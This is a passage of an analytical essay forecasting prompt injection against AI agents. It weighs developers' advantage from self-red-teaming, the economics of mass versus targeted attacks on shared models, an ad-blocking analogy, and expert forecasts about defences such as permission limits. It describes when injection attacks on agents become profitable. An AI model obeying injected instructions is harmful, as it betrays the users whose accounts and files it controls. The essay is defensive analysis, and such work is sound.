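Developers currently have the advantage in prompt injection because they can use a new model to attack itself before releasing it. Secrecy adds to this lead, since most researchers, as Kurakin and colleagues point out, don't share their automated attackers for fear of misuse. The only public attacker they could reproduce succeeded in two of 80 scenarios against a protected Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was far from Google's strongest model.

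This is the least certain of the ten judgements. It rests on about a year of results from a few companies, and one leaked attacking model could remove much of the lead. It also doesn't cover businesses that keep old models or use open-weight ones.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

About a fifth of people in a survey had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet far fewer have their accounts emptied each year. Florêncio and Herley explain the difference by changing the usual picture of an attack. Security experts often imagine one attacker studying one victim and exploiting the weakest point. But two billion internet users can't each have a personal attacker, so most attackers have to try the same method on a crowd. Their expected profit is:

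**profit = (1 − s)(p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … + pₙgₙ) − C**

Here pᵢ is the chance that user i falls for the attack, gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that user, s is the chance that a bank or other company stops the fraud, and C is the cost of attacking all n users. Attackers can't include only the profitable victims, because they usually have to pay for the attack before they know who those victims are.

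In a hypothetical attack, 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as a password, and software can find the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, an attacker can get into one account in a million. With $100 in each account, that is worth an average of a hundredth of a cent per person attacked. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they all reach the same accounts, and each one's average share falls to a ten-thousandth of a cent.

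Careless users therefore benefit from other people's caution. They also benefit from being careless in different ways, because an attack that works on only a few people may never repay its cost. Florêncio and Herley conclude that diversity can matter more than strength.

AI agents weaken this protection because many people use the same model. Suppose an attack costs $575 to find, the rough figure reached earlier for Gemini 4 Argon. If a million people are split evenly among 100 different agents and the attack works on only one, it can reach 10,000 people, so finding it costs almost six cents per person. If they all use the same agent, the cost falls to about a twentieth of a cent per person. Users still have different files, permissions and habits, so an attack that works on every copy of a model won't be equally profitable against every user.

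AI can also make it cheaper to choose victims and tailor attacks to them. *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (Roitzsch, 2010) presents Herley's earlier calculation about a spam campaign that earned about $2,800 from 350 million emails. At an hour of minimum-wage work per victim, that money would have covered only 386 people. Even if personal details made people 4.5 times as likely to respond, adding them would have been profitable only if it cost less than $0.00002 per email.

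Using a language model to personalise emails at a tenth of a cent each would still be 50 times too expensive for that campaign. But if the criminal behind the $88,000 invoices kept half of each payment, personalisation would pay for itself with one extra success in 44 million emails. Cheap AI should therefore matter most for frauds that earn much more per target than pharmacy spam but too little to justify a person's time.

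Florêncio and Herley's model explains why a vulnerability can exist for years without much harm. As they acknowledge, it doesn't cover attackers who target a particular person. Those attackers look for the weakest point, so an executive whose agent controls valuable accounts shouldn't expect the protection that ordinary users get from being one of many possible targets.

### An earlier forecast: ad blocking

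Forecasting from structure has been tried before. Storey, Reisman and colleagues (2017), in *The Future of Ad Blocking*, rejected the common view that publishers and ad blockers would escalate forever. In their model, a user and a website are always in one of four states:

1. The user sees the ads.
2. The blocker hides them.
3. The site has detected the blocker.
4. The blocker has disabled the site's detector as well.

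This divides the arms race into three smaller contests, and the researchers argued that users had an advantage in each.

Users had the advantage in the contest over ad blocking because the law requires ads to be recognisable to people. A publisher can disguise an ad's code but has to leave a visible label such as "Sponsored". In August 2016 Facebook changed its code so that the leading blockers could not tell its ads from ordinary posts, which contributed to about $1 billion a year in extra advertising revenue. A research prototype that looked for the visible label instead identified all 50 Facebook ads in a test.

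Ad blockers had the advantage over sites trying to detect them because a browser extension has more authority than the scripts on a page. It can give those scripts false answers about what the user sees, and a prototype that did this went undetected on 50 sites that check for ad blockers. The same authority let a blocker alter a site's detector, while the site couldn't alter the blocker. Altering detectors scaled poorly, though, because the 50 sites used 40 different ones.

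Storey and colleagues concluded that users had reason for optimism, and said that friendly browsers and a favourable legal climate could decide the outcome. Publishers haven't defeated ad blocking since then, but the main blockers still rely on the labour-intensive lists of known ads that the new methods were meant to improve on. YouTube began a wide campaign against ad blockers in 2023, and both sides have kept responding to each other's changes.

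Storey and colleagues' model correctly identified that browser makers could decide the contest, but it couldn't predict what Google would do. They had warned that makers funded by advertising might not be sympathetic to ad blockers. Google, which makes Chrome and earns most of its money from advertising, introduced new rules that restrict how Chrome extensions can filter web traffic. By 2025 it was disabling older extensions, including the full version of the popular blocker uBlock Origin. Some browser makers have remained friendly to blockers, as the researchers expected, so users can switch to Firefox or Brave.

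Text CAPTCHAs are another test of the method. In 2010 their structure clearly favoured websites over software, and that advantage lasted about four years, until software could read nearly any distorted text. A forecast of this kind is reliable only if its assumptions about technology hold.

For injection, permission limits have the same kind of advantage as a browser extension, since the software that enforces them has more authority than the text the model reads. But the agent's developer controls that software, as Google controls Chrome, and may also have commercial reasons to loosen the rules. The legal argument doesn't apply to injection, because criminals won't label their injections. We can therefore judge from structure which defences are capable of lasting, but it is a poor guide to when, or whether, companies will adopt them.

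### What experts have predicted

People who have published forecasts expect injection to persist, but for different reasons. In December 2025, OpenAI compared injection with online scams but still expected to make attacks harder and more expensive, because it can study its own models from the inside, knows its defences and has more computing power than outside attackers.

Results since then mostly support this. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had resisted all the human attacks from the Gray Swan competition when OpenAI replayed them. But old attacks are an easy test, and Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved".

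Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) similarly predicted that no model would be completely immune, and aimed to make attacks harder. That prediction has held up well, since attacks on Argon take more tries than attacks on earlier Gemini models but still sometimes succeed.

Kurakin and colleagues now think that human attackers may soon stop finding attacks that work against the best models. Fewer than 1% of attacks replayed from the competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Even so, the researchers conclude that training probably shouldn't be the only defence.

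David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent injection, and he bases this on how language models process text. Better test scores don't refute his view, because a model can become very hard to fool without becoming impossible to fool. If anything, the tests of CaMeL and Progent support his advice to rely on limits outside the model.

Schneier and Raghavan's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (January 2026) calls injection "an unsolvable problem" for agents, but it also says that nobody knows whether an immune language model is possible, which is more defensible. It says that models regularly fall for tricks that wouldn't fool a young child. That may still be true of weaker models, but the best ones now rarely fall for crude attacks.

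They also suggest that an agent can have only two of three qualities: speed, intelligence and security. The trade-off is real, but it can be less severe than this implies, as GPT-5.5's modest losses under CaMeL on industrial tasks suggest.

According to CIR Magazine's *Firms warned over AI vulnerability misunderstanding*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection could lead to worse data breaches than SQL injection did in the 2010s. Nothing close to that has happened yet, but SQL injection took more than a decade to peak, by which time companies had built databases into much of the web. By contrast, most companies are still deciding how much authority to give their agents.
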